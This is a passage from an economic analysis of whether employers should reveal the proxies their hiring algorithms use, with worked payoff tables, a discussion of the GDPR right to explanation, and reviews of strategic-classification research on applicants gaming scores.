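Under the transparent rule, an education guarantees a job, so an applicant gets the wage minus the cost of education, or nothing if education costs more than the wage. Under the opaque rule, an education costs the same but may not lead to a job. A type therefore can't lose from transparency if any of its members get an education under the opaque rule, so only a type that does better without an education under that rule can lose.

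If nobody gets educated under the opaque rule, transparency hurts H types if education costs them more than 0.2, and L types if it costs them more than 0.8.

The table shows each type's average payoff under the opaque rule and then under the transparent rule. The last column is the surplus per applicant, which is the employer's profit plus the applicants' payoffs.

| Pair | Educated, opaque rule | H type | L type | Surplus |
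|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.64 → 0.84 |
| 2 | Nobody | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.64 → 0.57 |
| 2 | All H types, half of L types | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0 → 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.57 |
| 3 | Nobody | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| 3 | 10 in 13 H types, 5 in 13 L types | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.13 → 0.40 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| 3 | All H types, half of L types | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0 → 0.40 | 0.65 → 0.78 |
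| 4 | All H types, half of L types | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0 → 0.40 | 0.77 → 0.90 |

At pair 1, both types lose 0.20. The employer gains 0.40, so it could compensate every applicant and still gain, but with a fixed wage it has no reason to do so. If the H types were already getting an education under the opaque rule, transparency would change nothing for anyone.

At pair 2, the employer's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.30 if nobody was getting an education before, but applicants lose more than the employer gains. Wages don't affect the surplus, because the employer pays exactly what the workers receive. That leaves three changes per 100 applicants:

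- The employer hires the 8 H types who lack the proxy, and their talent adds 16 to output.
- Education adds 20 to the output of the H types and costs them 16.
- Education adds 30 to the output of the L types and costs them 57.

The surplus falls by 7 because L types get education that costs them 0.95 and adds only 0.5 to their output. They do this because it earns them a wage of 1. This is the waste Spence worried about, even though education is productive here.

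The result at pair 2 reverses if all H types and half the L types were already getting an education. Both types of applicant then gain slightly from transparency, and the employer loses. The selection rule that Wang and colleagues use therefore makes transparency look as bad as possible for applicants.

### Pair 3 and the corrected equilibrium

Wang and colleagues conclude that transparency benefits applicants when costs are like those of pair 3, but they compare transparency with the equilibrium in which only some H types get an education, which doesn't exist at those costs. The conclusion still holds if both types randomise, because both are then willing to get an education under the opaque rule, and transparency guarantees the job to anyone with an education. H types gain about 0.07 and L types about 0.27.

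If nobody gets an education under the opaque rule, H types lose 0.20 from a move to the transparent rule because they already had a good chance of a job at no cost. L types gain 0.20 because they can now guarantee themselves a job at a cost of 0.6. The total rises from 0.44 to 0.48 per applicant, as the theorem predicts, but only because there are more L types than H types.

Transparency can even lower applicants' total payoff. If education cost L types 0.7 instead of 0.6, transparency would reduce the average payoff from 0.44 to 0.42, although under Theorem 2 it should help at these costs. With the equilibria corrected, this part of the theorem also depends on equilibrium selection.

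### People with and without the proxy

The averages for each type hide another difference. Once the employer has made its decisions under an opaque rule, the people with the proxy have done much better than the rest. If nobody gets an education under the opaque rule at pair 2, the effects of transparency are:

| Applicants | Number | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H types with the proxy | 32 | 1 | 0.60 |
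| H types without it | 8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| L types with the proxy | 12 | 1 | 0.05 |
| L types without it | 48 | 0 | 0.05 |

Transparency makes 56 applicants better off and 44 worse off, but applicants lose as a group. Most of those who gain do so only slightly, though the 8 talented people without the proxy go from no job to 0.60. At pair 1, only those 8 gain. The 44 people with the proxy lose, and the 48 L types without it get nothing under either rule.

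These differences might even out over several applications if every employer used a different proxy. But if many employers bought the same hiring software, the same talented people could lose every time, however high the average chance of a job across all H types.

### When everybody gains

Wang and colleagues also find that transparency can make both the employer and the applicants better off. This requires moderate costs, like those of pair 3, and education productive enough to pass the employer's threshold, β₂, which is 0.60 in the example.

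Suppose β is 0.65 and both types randomise under the opaque rule. Applicants' payoffs don't depend on β, so the payoff again rises from 0.53 to 0.60 for H types and from 0.13 to 0.40 for L types. The employer's profit rises from about 0.439 to 0.45. Applicants get nearly all the benefit, gaining about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.011 for the employer.

This case arises only if the market starts in the equilibrium where both types randomise, which is probably a tipping point. If nobody were getting an education, H types would lose. If all H types and most L types were already getting one, the employer would earn 0.495 by keeping the proxy secret and would lose by revealing it. Everyone can gain, but an employer shouldn't count on it.

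### What commitment costs applicants

When an employer with commitment keeps L types out by promising to hire only some educated applicants, Wang shows that applicants' total payoff is

θ(C_L − C_H).

Education then raises expected wages by C_L and costs H types C_H, so they gain only the difference, C_L − C_H. L types, whose cost is C_L, gain nothing. The closer the two costs are, the less H types gain.

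| Pair | Applicants without commitment | Applicants with commitment | Employer without commitment | Employer with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Commitment makes applicants worse off and the employer better off, but by different amounts. At pair 2, applicants lose 0.05 and the employer gains 0.27, because L types no longer spend 0.95 each on education. At pair 3, applicants lose 0.40 and the employer gains only 0.06, because keeping the L types out means turning away 16 educated H types who would each have produced 2.5.

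Wang concludes that more transparency can leave applicants worse off, because an employer that publishes binding odds takes more from them than one that publishes only the features it uses. This holds for the promise she analyses, but at pair 3 the employer could earn the same 0.36 by promising to hire every educated applicant and 40% of the rest. H types would then get 0.60 and L types 0.40, as they do without commitment, and the surplus would be 0.84 instead of 0.44.

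If the share of H types were above 0.4, the employer would prefer to hire some uneducated applicants, and commitment would not harm applicants. The harm therefore comes from the employer's promise to reject good candidates, which is worthwhile for the employer only when H types are fairly scarce.

### Would a right to an explanation help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions may not make people better off, because applicants who know the rule may have to pay for an education that sets them apart no better than before and brings them the same wage.

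Pairs 1 and 2 support this if nobody gets an education under the opaque rule. But at those pairs the employer gains from transparency, so it has a reason to reveal the proxy even without a law. A legal duty has the most effect on employers who would rather keep their rules secret. At pair 4, the employer prefers secrecy, and forcing it to reveal the proxy would raise applicants' average payoff from 0.32 to 0.60. At pair 3, when both types randomise and β is 0.5, the employer also prefers secrecy and applicants would also gain from disclosure. Wang and colleagues find that the employer and the applicants usually want opposite things, which suggests that overriding the employer's choice would often help applicants.

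One exception is when education costs both types more than the wage. Transparency then leaves nobody with a job, and everyone loses. Everyone also loses at pair 2 if nobody was getting an education before and education adds only 0.3 to output. Applicants' payoff falls from 0.44 to 0.27 and the employer's from 0.20 to 0.10. The draft's advice to managers also implies that employers keep their rules secret by mistake when they would gain from revealing them. If so, a transparency law could hurt applicants at pairs 1 and 2.

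The model also leaves out several main reasons for wanting an explanation. Its employer always reads an applicant's features correctly, so nobody loses a job because of a wrong entry in a database. Its applicants differ only in talent, cost of education and the proxy, so it can't show whether the proxy disadvantages women or an ethnic minority. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that exposing hidden bias is a separate argument for transparency, and limit their conclusion to people's right to know which factors count. But that right may matter for reasons other than wages. Someone turned down by a machine may feel owed a reason, whether or not it helps them get the next job. The model gives that no value, so it can't show that applicants would be better off without an explanation, even if it shows that one might lower their pay.

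European Union law already gives people such a right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer that decides this way must give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it collects their data and when they ask. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people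 must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving them a complex formula isn't. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This is closest to the model's transparent rule without commitment. The GDPR may require an employer to tell a rejected applicant that glasses would have made the difference, but it doesn't bind the employer to hire a fixed share of the people who wear them. The main difference is that the model's employer tells everyone before they decide whether to get an education, while a detailed explanation may reach only those who ask for one after a rejection. Unless those who receive an explanation pass it on, most applicants will still face an opaque rule.

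## Costly faking, mixed features and flexible wages

The model so far assumes that applicants can fake a revealed proxy at almost no cost, that the wage is fixed, and that education cannot be faked. Wang relaxes the first two assumptions in an appendix to her dissertation. Relaxing the third requires other models, because each feature in hers can be either gamed or improved, not both.

### When faking costs something

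Some proxies take effort to fake. Wang's examples are a doctoral programme that counts the international conferences an applicant has attended, and a firm whose software judges the pace or pitch of an applicant's voice in an interview. Let c be the cost of faking the proxy. This cost matters only under a transparent rule, where applicants who lack the proxy decide whether to fake it.

If the cost of faking the proxy, c, is at least the wage, nobody fakes it, because even a certain job wouldn't repay the cost. The proxy therefore remains informative after the employer reveals it. When education costs both types less than the wage, in Wang's model the 32 H types and 12 L types with the proxy get an education, and the employer hires only them. It earns 0.42 per applicant, compared with 0.30 when faking is free. When education costs both types more than the wage, the employer earns 0.20, compared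 with 0 when faking is free. At pair 1, where only H types find education worth its cost, the employer earns 0.60 in both cases.

If c is below the wage, an applicant without the proxy has to pay for both the faking and the education. At pair 3, where education costs an H type 0.4 and an L type 0.6, Wang's formulas give these profits:

| Cost of faking | Educated applicants with the proxy | Employer's profit |
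|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 40 H types, 60 L types | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 H types, 12 L types | 0.54 |
| Above 0.6 | 32 H types, 12 L types | 0.42 |

In the middle row, H types can afford both and L types can't. (For the top row, Wang's proof has the employer hire every educated applicant, with or without the proxy. Nobody would then bother to fake it, and the 56 people without it wouldn't be worth hiring. The profit is still correct if everyone fakes the proxy.)

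Wang concludes that the employer never earns less when faking is costly than when it is free. People who have the proxy naturally are more talented on average than the whole market, so the employer benefits from anything that stops others from faking it. She adds that transparency becomes attractive in more cases as c rises. Her formulas don't quite support this, because at pair 3 a moderate cost is better for the employer than a high one.

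The profit of 0.54 is also fragile. Suppose c is 0.5 and someone applies with education but without the proxy. An H type would gain from applying this way if the employer hired more than 50% of such applicants, and an L type only if it hired more than 60%. Under the strict D1 test, the employer should therefore believe the applicant is an H type. H types then stop faking the proxy, and L types follow them until the employer only breaks even on educated applicants without the proxy. The profit falls to 0.42.

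### A proxy that survives

There is a bigger problem when c is high. Wang finds an equilibrium for each combination of costs, but she doesn't choose the one that applicants like best, as she does for the opaque employer, and choosing it reverses the result.

Suppose c is above the wage at pair 3 and nobody with the proxy gets an education. The employer is willing to hire all 44 people with the proxy, since 73% of them are H types. They are already sure of a job at no cost, so none of them could gain from an education, whatever the employer believed about it. The employer earns 0.20, compared with 0.30 when faking is free. Any educated people without the proxy add nothing to its profit, because L types join them until the employer breaks even. Both types prefer this outcome to the one where people with the proxy pay for an education.

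The employer does worse if faking costs slightly less than the wage. At a cost of 0.9, 20 L types fake the proxy, which raises the number of L types in group A to 32, the same as the number of H types. The employer breaks even on the group and hires 90% of it, which makes faking just worth its cost. An H type who already has the proxy expects 0.9 without an education and could get at most 0.6 with one, so they don't get one, and the employer earns nothing.

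| Pair 3, transparent rule | Wang's equilibrium | Applicants' preferred equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Faking is free | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Faking costs 0.9 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Faking costs more than the wage | 0.42 | 0.20 |

If the proxy is too costly to fake, it remains informative, and H types can keep relying on it instead of getting an education, as they do under the opaque rule. The applicants' preferred outcome seems more likely if nobody was getting an education beforehand. When the employer reveals the proxy, the people who have it learn that their jobs are safe, so they have little reason to start getting an education.

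Transparency isn't always worthwhile for the employer, even in Wang's more favourable equilibrium. In the introduction to the 2020 draft, Wang and colleagues suggest that if a proxy were very costly to change, revealing it would be at least as good for the employer as hiding it. But at pair 4, the employer earns 0.42 by revealing such a proxy and 0.45 by hiding it. Under the opaque rule, L types don't know whether they have the proxy, and half of them don't get an education. Once the employer reveals it, all 12 L types who have it know that an education will get them the job.

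### When faking costs L types more

If faking costs L types more than it costs H types, Wang finds that the employer does at least as well as when it costs both the same. Suppose that, at pair 3, faking costs an H type 0.1 and an L type 0.5. Faking and education together then cost each of the 8 H types who lack the proxy 0.5, and they get a job that pays 1. The same two steps would cost an L type 1.1, so the 48 L types without the proxy stay out, and the employer earns 0.54.

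This time the outcome passes the D1 test. An H type now saves only 0.1 by not faking the proxy, so they would apply without it only if the employer hired more than 90% of such applicants. An L type would do so if the employer hired more than 60%, so the employer should infer that an educated applicant without the proxy is an L type.

The same faking costs also give a profit of 0.54 at pair 4. In both cases the employer earns more than the 0.45 it gets in its best opaque equilibrium. When faking was free, transparency without commitment never achieved this. The proxy has become a second signal of the kind Spence described, which H types can acquire at lower cost. An employer that wants to publish its rules would therefore do well to choose proxies that are easy for good applicants to acquire and hard for the rest, which is a much stricter requirement than being hard to fake.

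### When the employer can change the wage

With a fixed wage, a transparent employer keeps all the extra output from education. An opaque employer might make up for its less educated workforce by paying less, which could remove the advantage of transparency. Wang therefore lets the employer set a different wage under each rule.

She argues that H types need a higher wage to get an education under an opaque rule than under a transparent one. Under the opaque rule, when nobody else is educated, the wage must be at least C_H/(1 − λ), or five times the cost of education. Under the transparent rule, it only has to cover the cost. If education costs an H type 0.4, the minimum wages are 2 under the opaque rule and 0.4 under the transparent one. An employer using a transparent rule can therefore cut the wage a long way before H types give up education.

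Wang keeps the wage high enough that the average uneducated applicant isn't worth hiring under the transparent rule, and educated people without the proxy aren't worth hiring under the opaque one. In the example, this sets a wage floor of 0.8. The table gives the employer's profit at the original wage and at the floor. In the opaque columns, nobody gets an education at pairs 1 to 3, and all H types and some L types get one at pair 4.

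| Pair | Opaque, wage 1 | Opaque, wage 0.8 | Transparent, wage 1 | Transparent, wage 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.288 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.288 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.288 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The effect is largest in Pair 2, where an education costs an L type 0.95, so L types stop getting one as soon as the wage drops below that. A lower wage therefore has the same effect as the promise to hire only 95% of educated applicants, but the employer isn't tempted to go back on it, because that would mean paying workers more. But applicants' average payoff under the transparent rule falls from 0.27 to 0.16.

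Wang proves that if the employer prefers transparency at the original wage, it still does when it can cut the wage under both rules. In explaining this result, she also says that wage cuts strengthen the preference, which isn't always true. At pair 1, the employer can cut the wage to the floor under either rule, but it saves slightly more under the opaque rule because it pays 44 people instead of 40. The advantage of transparency therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.392.

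The proof covers only the regions where transparency was already the better choice, so it doesn't apply to pair 4. In pair 4, cutting the wage reduces the advantage of secrecy from 0.15 to 0.01, because the transparent employer hires all 100 applicants and saves on each one. Wang's result could therefore probably be strengthened.

She also leaves out wage rises, which she calls less straightforward, but they could help the opaque employer. Suppose an education costs H types 0.22 and L types 1.2. At a wage of 1, H types would gain only 0.2 from an education, so they don't get one, and the opaque employer earns 0.20. If it raises the wage to 1.11, H types gain 0.222 and all get an education, while L types still don't. The employer's profit rises to about 0.56. A transparent employer could earn 0.68 by cutting the wage to 0.8, so transparency is still better, but a modest pay rise would achieve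 most of the same gain without revealing the hiring rule. At pair 1, a pay rise wouldn't work because the wage would have to reach 2.

The model also has only one employer, so nobody turns down a low wage for a better offer. Where employers compete for talented people, a firm that revealed its proxy and cut its pay by a fifth might lose its best applicants to other firms.

### Studying and cheating for the same score

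People can buy essays or study just enough to pass, so a degree doesn't always make its holder more productive. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked what an evaluator can do when honest and dishonest effort raise the same score.

In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. Each activity raises one or more visible features, usually with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort behind them, and announces a rule that turns the features into a score. The person then chooses the division of effort that gives the highest score.

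In the authors' classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, students cheat. If the two count equally, students study, because an hour of studying adds 2 to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, students study whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

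Whether such a rule exists depends on how much effort it takes to replace studying. To match an hour of study on both pieces of work, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so studying is more efficient. If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes. No sensible grading scheme could then persuade anyone to study, because a student who did could always get better marks by switching to cheating and copying.

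Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this comparison determines, in general, whether a rule can produce the desired effort. If people can replace that effort with less effort of other kinds, without lowering any feature, no rule that rewards higher features will produce it. If they can't, some weighted sum of the features will, although finding the right weights requires knowing how effort turns into marks.

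If faking a degree is easier than earning one, an employer that relies only on degrees can't encourage real learning by changing the reward for having one, because the change affects faking and earning equally. The employer needs another feature that real learning also improves and a fake degree doesn't, such as performance on a work test. If the employer reveals a proxy that everyone can fake, it is left with one useful feature, so it may have to add another at the same time.

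Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't cover the information an employer loses when it reveals a proxy, because their evaluator keeps to the rule it announced and isn't trying to tell talented people from others. They also assume that people always want a higher score, but an applicant may be content with a score that gets them hired. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) addresses this case, in which people put in only enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing.

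### A stricter threshold

A pass mark affects people differently depending on how far they are from it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that accepts everyone whose score reaches an announced threshold. The firm can't see whether an applicant is qualified, but qualified applicants tend to have higher scores. Applicants can manipulate their score, improve, or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement both raise the score by an uncertain amount, but only improvement makes an unqualified applicant qualified. The paper assumes that manipulation costs less and that improvement is more likely to produce a large increase.

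The simulations use rough figures from the credit market. Paying to be added to someone else's credit record might raise a score by 7 to 45 points, while repaying on time or taking out a loan designed to build credit might raise it by 45 to 85. Someone 5 points short of the threshold is therefore sure to succeed by manipulating their score and has no reason to pay more to improve. Someone 45 points short would almost certainly fail by manipulating and succeed by improving. Someone 90 points short does neither.

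If improving is easy enough, applicants just below the threshold manipulate, those further down improve, and those at the bottom do nothing. If it is very hard, everyone who acts manipulates. If it is moderately hard, a second group further down also manipulates, because their chances of success are too low to justify improving but high enough to justify the smaller effort of manipulating.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compared a firm that expects people to manipulate or improve their scores with one that sets its threshold as if scores never changed. Under their assumptions, the firm that expects these responses sets a higher threshold. Fewer unqualified people then get in by manipulating, because some who would have done so are now too far below the threshold for it to work. More people improve if improvement isn't too burdensome. But some qualified people who would have passed without doing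 anything now fall just short and have to manipulate. This doesn't hurt the firm, which wants to accept them anyway, but it puts an extra burden on them.

The proof requires many conditions on how scores are distributed and how far each action can raise them. Simulations based on American credit scores relaxed some of these conditions. The firm that anticipated responses still earned more than the other firm and produced more improvement among unqualified people, but it set a lower threshold in groups where most people were unqualified. The safer conclusion is that a firm should take people's responses into account when it sets a threshold, whether that means raising or lowering it.

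Revealing a proxy in the hiring model works somewhat like raising the threshold, because an uneducated applicant with the proxy was good enough before and no longer is. But in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, anyone who improves becomes someone the firm wants, whereas in the hiring model an educated L type is still worth less than the wage. The employer therefore loses money when a stricter standard sends more L types into education, as it does at pair 4.

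### Fairness rules and the incentive to improve

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also considered a firm that must treat two demographic groups equally, either by accepting the same share of each group or by accepting the same share of the qualified people in each. Such a firm typically lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the other. They found that this reduces improvement and increases manipulation by unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, and has the opposite effects in the advantaged group.

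The effect appears even when both groups face the same costs and benefits and differ only in their past scores and qualifications. A lower threshold allows more people to pass by manipulation and others to pass without changing anything.

In the simulations with African American and white borrowers, the damage depended on whether the firm anticipated people's responses. When a firm that didn't anticipate them had to accept equal shares of both groups, it cut the threshold for African American borrowers sharply, and fewer of them became qualified than without the fairness rule. A firm that anticipated them made a much smaller cut, because it expected some of the gap to close through improvement. The paper therefore recommends combining fairness rules with an analysis of how people will respond.

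### Putting less weight on a feature people game

Wang and colleagues describe revealing a proxy as a way of giving it less weight, and compare this with work by economists who recommend reducing that weight deliberately. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied a decision-maker who wants to estimate something hidden, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The search engine's measure combines the site's relevance with its owner's efforts to climb the ranking. Owners differ in how well they can raise their ranking, and they all put more effort into it when the search engine gives the measure more weight.

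In the simplest version of their example, relevance and skill at gaming are unrelated and vary equally. If w is the weight on the measure, the average squared error of the ranking is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in relevance, and the second is the error from gaming. The amount of gaming is proportional to w, and the search engine multiplies it by w again in computing the ranking, so its effect on the ranking grows with w² and the squared error grows with w⁴.

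A search engine that didn't expect any gaming would set w to 1 and have an error of 1, no better than if it had ignored the measure. If it kept re-estimating the weight as owners adapted, it would settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.317. The error is lowest, at 0.289, when the weight is about 0.59. Since 0.68 already fits the data best, lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm, while the drop in gaming makes the data more informative straight away. The search engine has to commit to the lower weight, because once owners game less, a weight of 0.74 would fit the data better.

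The hiring model reaches its result by a different route:

| | Frankel and Kartik | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on gaming | Less of it | Everyone games the proxy |
| Information in the gamed feature | Increases | Disappears |
| Source of the gain | More accurate decisions | Education |
| Needs commitment | Yes | No |

Frankel and Kartik's model also shows why the proxy in the hiring model has to be a yes-or-no feature. In their main model, gaming destroys information only because some people do more of it than others. If every website raised its measure by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount and lose nothing. Glasses stop being informative because people who already wear them can't wear more, so everyone ends up at the same maximum. With a proxy such as typing speed, talented people might stay ahead after everyone had practised. The employer would then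 lose less information by revealing the proxy, but revealing it would also do less to push H types into education.

The advice to put less weight on a measure can be wrong when the decision-maker values what people do to raise it. Frankel and Kartik mention an employee whose past output partly reflects effort that the firm wants to encourage, and a school that wants its students to work. More weight may then be better, even if it makes the measure less accurate. More weight can also be better if skill at gaming is itself useful. In the simplest version of the example, the decision-maker should use more than the re-estimated weight once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what it is looking for. An employer that uses a degree that people can both earn and fake has to weigh these effects against each other.

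### If applicants could fake an education

How much of the hiring model still holds in that case depends on whether the employer was gaining from higher output or from better sorting. Suppose the employer at pair 2 reveals its proxy and every applicant has a degree, but some degrees are fake and teach nothing. The employer's profit per applicant from hiring everyone is then 0.5 times the share of real degrees, minus 0.2. This exceeds the 0.20 it made under the opaque rule when nobody had an education only if more than 80% of the degrees are real. If fewer than 40% are real, the employer loses money by hiring everyone.

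The gain from better sorting is less easily lost to faking. At pair 1, suppose H types can fake a degree for 0.2, but L types can't do it for less than the wage. All the H types buy fake degrees, and the employer earns 0.40 by hiring them. That is less than the 0.60 it would earn if the degrees were real, but twice the 0.20 it made while the proxy was secret. This is Spence's original market, where employers can identify talent by education even though it teaches nothing. If a fake degree costs L types 0.6, however, enough of them also buy one that the employer only breaks even, and it would have done better to keep its proxy secret.

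A proxy that people can acquire by becoming better at the job has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues excluded such proxies because an employer might publish one simply to encourage improvement, and they wanted to show that transparency could be more profitable even without that benefit. At pair 4, the transparent employer earns 0.15 less than the opaque one, and revealing the proxy leads 56 people to acquire it. If acquiring it raised each of those people's output by more than about 0.27, transparency would be the better choice there too.

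## When applicants can guess or learn an opaque rule

The opaque rule in the hiring model works only because applicants can't game a proxy they haven't identified. That is a strong assumption when the proxy is very easy to copy. For example, anyone who read the news report about Evolv's browser finding knew which browsers to use.

Suppose nobody has an education and a quarter of the applicants of each type who lack the proxy learn about it. Two more H types and 12 more L types then acquire it, and the employer's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.10 per applicant. If half of them learn about it, profit falls to zero. At pairs 1 and 2, H types still have no reason to get an education, because those who know the proxy are sure of a job and the others still expect an 80% chance of one. A leak can therefore deprive the employer of information without leading anyone to get an education, whereas full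 disclosure would lead some applicants to get one.

### Trying every likely feature

Applicants who haven't heard what the proxy is might try to cover all the possibilities, as they do in Wang's second reading of λ. In that reading, H types are more likely to hit the right feature, but L types have more reason to try. If the employer hires on the proxy alone, making sure they have the proxy raises L types' chance of a job by 80 percentage points and H types' by 20.

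Suppose λ is the natural link between talent and the proxy, and applicants have a list of features that must include the proxy. The outcome at pair 1 depends on the cost of acquiring the whole list, if nobody was getting an education to begin with:

| Cost of the whole list | What applicants do | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Nobody buys the list or an education | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Some L types buy the list | 0 |
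| Below 0.6 | H types get an education | 0.60 |

In the middle row, L types buy the list until the employer only breaks even on uneducated people with the proxy. The employer hires just enough of them to make the list worth its cost to an L type. H types still expect at least 0.6 without an education and would get 0.6 with one, so they don't get one. If the list is cheaper, L types keep buying it until the employer hires so few people on the proxy alone that H types do better with an education. The employer then earns as much as it would by revealing the proxy.

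So a secret rule that applicants can partly guess may be worse for the employer than one they can't guess at all or one they can guess easily. Some lists of guesses are impossible to cover, since nobody can speak both quickly and slowly in the same interview. People may also miss correlations that an algorithm finds. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), participants tried to stop an algorithm from predicting one of their characteristics. Telling them how it worked helped them notice correlations they otherwise overlooked.

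### Mistaken beliefs about the proxy

Applicants who can't identify the proxy may also misjudge how informative it is. In an extension, Wang lets applicants believe λ is higher or lower than it is, while the employer knows the true value. Their belief matters only under the opaque rule, where it determines who gets an education. The true λ then determines the employer's profit.

In the example, the true λ is 0.8. If nobody else has an education and the employer would hire anyone who got one, applicants stay out of education at these costs:

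| Applicants' belief about λ | H types stay out if education costs at least | L types stay out if education costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose an education costs H types 0.15 and L types 1.1. If H types have the correct belief about λ, they get an education and the employer earns 0.60 under either rule. If they instead think λ is 0.9, they expect an education to raise their chance of a job by only 10 percentage points, so they don't get one. The opaque employer then earns 0.20, and revealing the proxy would bring its profit back to 0.60.

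If λ really were 0.9, H types would also give up education, but the opaque employer would earn 0.30 because it would make fewer mistakes. When applicants overestimate the proxy, the employer gets applicants with less education, as it would with a better proxy, but does not select among them any more accurately. This is the main reason overestimation favours transparency.

Wang says that it does so "generally speaking", but there are exceptions. An L type whose education costs 0.85 would get an education with a belief of 0.9 but not with the correct belief. In Wang's analysis, this can raise the level that β must exceed for transparency to be worthwhile from 0.40 to 0.60. The outcome also depends on which equilibrium is selected, because if H types were already getting an education, one who dropped out alone would get nothing, however good they thought the proxy was.

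An employer that wants to keep its rule secret can benefit when applicants underestimate λ. If an education costs H types 0.25 and L types 1.1, H types with the correct belief about λ don't get one. If they think λ is 0.7, they do, and the employer earns 0.60 without revealing anything. An employer might therefore benefit from understating how good its algorithm is.

Applicants might not notice their mistake for some time. If nobody has an education, people who believe λ is 0.9 expect the employer to hire 42 of every 100 applicants, but it hires 44. They would have to compare the results of talented and untalented applicants to see the difference.

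### Learning from other people's results

Applicants may also try to work out a rule from what happened to people they know. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that designs its rule to withstand manipulation by people who know it, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants estimate the rule from past decisions and change their features to suit their estimate. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as

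(error rate when applicants respond to their estimate) − (error rate when they respond to the true rule).

If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

Suppose 100 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. The job is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 10 points, but the extra points don't make anyone more qualified. If the employer sets the pass mark at 60 and publishes it, everyone who starts at 50 or above reaches it and nobody below 50 finds it worth trying, so the employer makes no mistakes.

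Now suppose the employer keeps the mark secret and assumes that applicants will guess it more or less correctly.

| Applicants' belief about the pass mark | What they do | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those from 50 to 60 raise their score to 60 | 0 |
| 57 | Those from 47 to 57 raise their score to 57 | 10 |
| 63 | Those from 53 to 63 raise their score to 63 | 3 |

If applicants believe the mark is 57, the employer rejects every qualified person who started below 60. Most of them stopped three points short, and the rest thought they had already passed. If applicants believe the mark is 63, the employer loses only the people who started between 50 and 53, because they gave up. A small error in applicants' beliefs can cause many mistakes because so many people aim exactly for where they think the mark is.

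The employer could limit the damage if it knew what applicants believed. If they believed the mark was 57, it could lower the real mark to 57 and make only three mistakes, by accepting the unqualified people from 47 to 50. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a firm that knows how applicants will respond to each rule can learn a good one from data, even if it keeps the rule secret. But a firm that keeps its rule secret usually has to guess how applicants will respond. The employer in the hiring model doesn't have to guess, because it hires after seeing what applicants have done.

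The price of opacity can also be negative. If the employer had set the mark too low, at 55, publishing it would let in five unqualified people, those from 45 to 50. If it were hidden and applicants thought it was 57, the two lowest would not try, and the employer would make three mistakes instead of five.

Ghalme and colleagues show that the price of opacity is positive, so publishing is better, if the share of applicants whose results change under secrecy is more than twice the published rule's error rate. At best, secrecy corrects every mistake that the published rule would make. If it changes more than twice that many results, more than half of the changes must be new mistakes. With a mark of 60, secrecy changes three or ten results and the published rule makes no mistakes, so the condition holds. With a mark of 55 and a belief of 57, secrecy changes two results and the published rule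 makes five mistakes, so the condition fails.

The paper also tests the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, by simulating how borrowers would change their applications. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each borrower learned from only a few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Borrowers with few contacts fared worst. In one simulated case, a borrower would have got a loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion from those refusals, changed her application and lost the loan.

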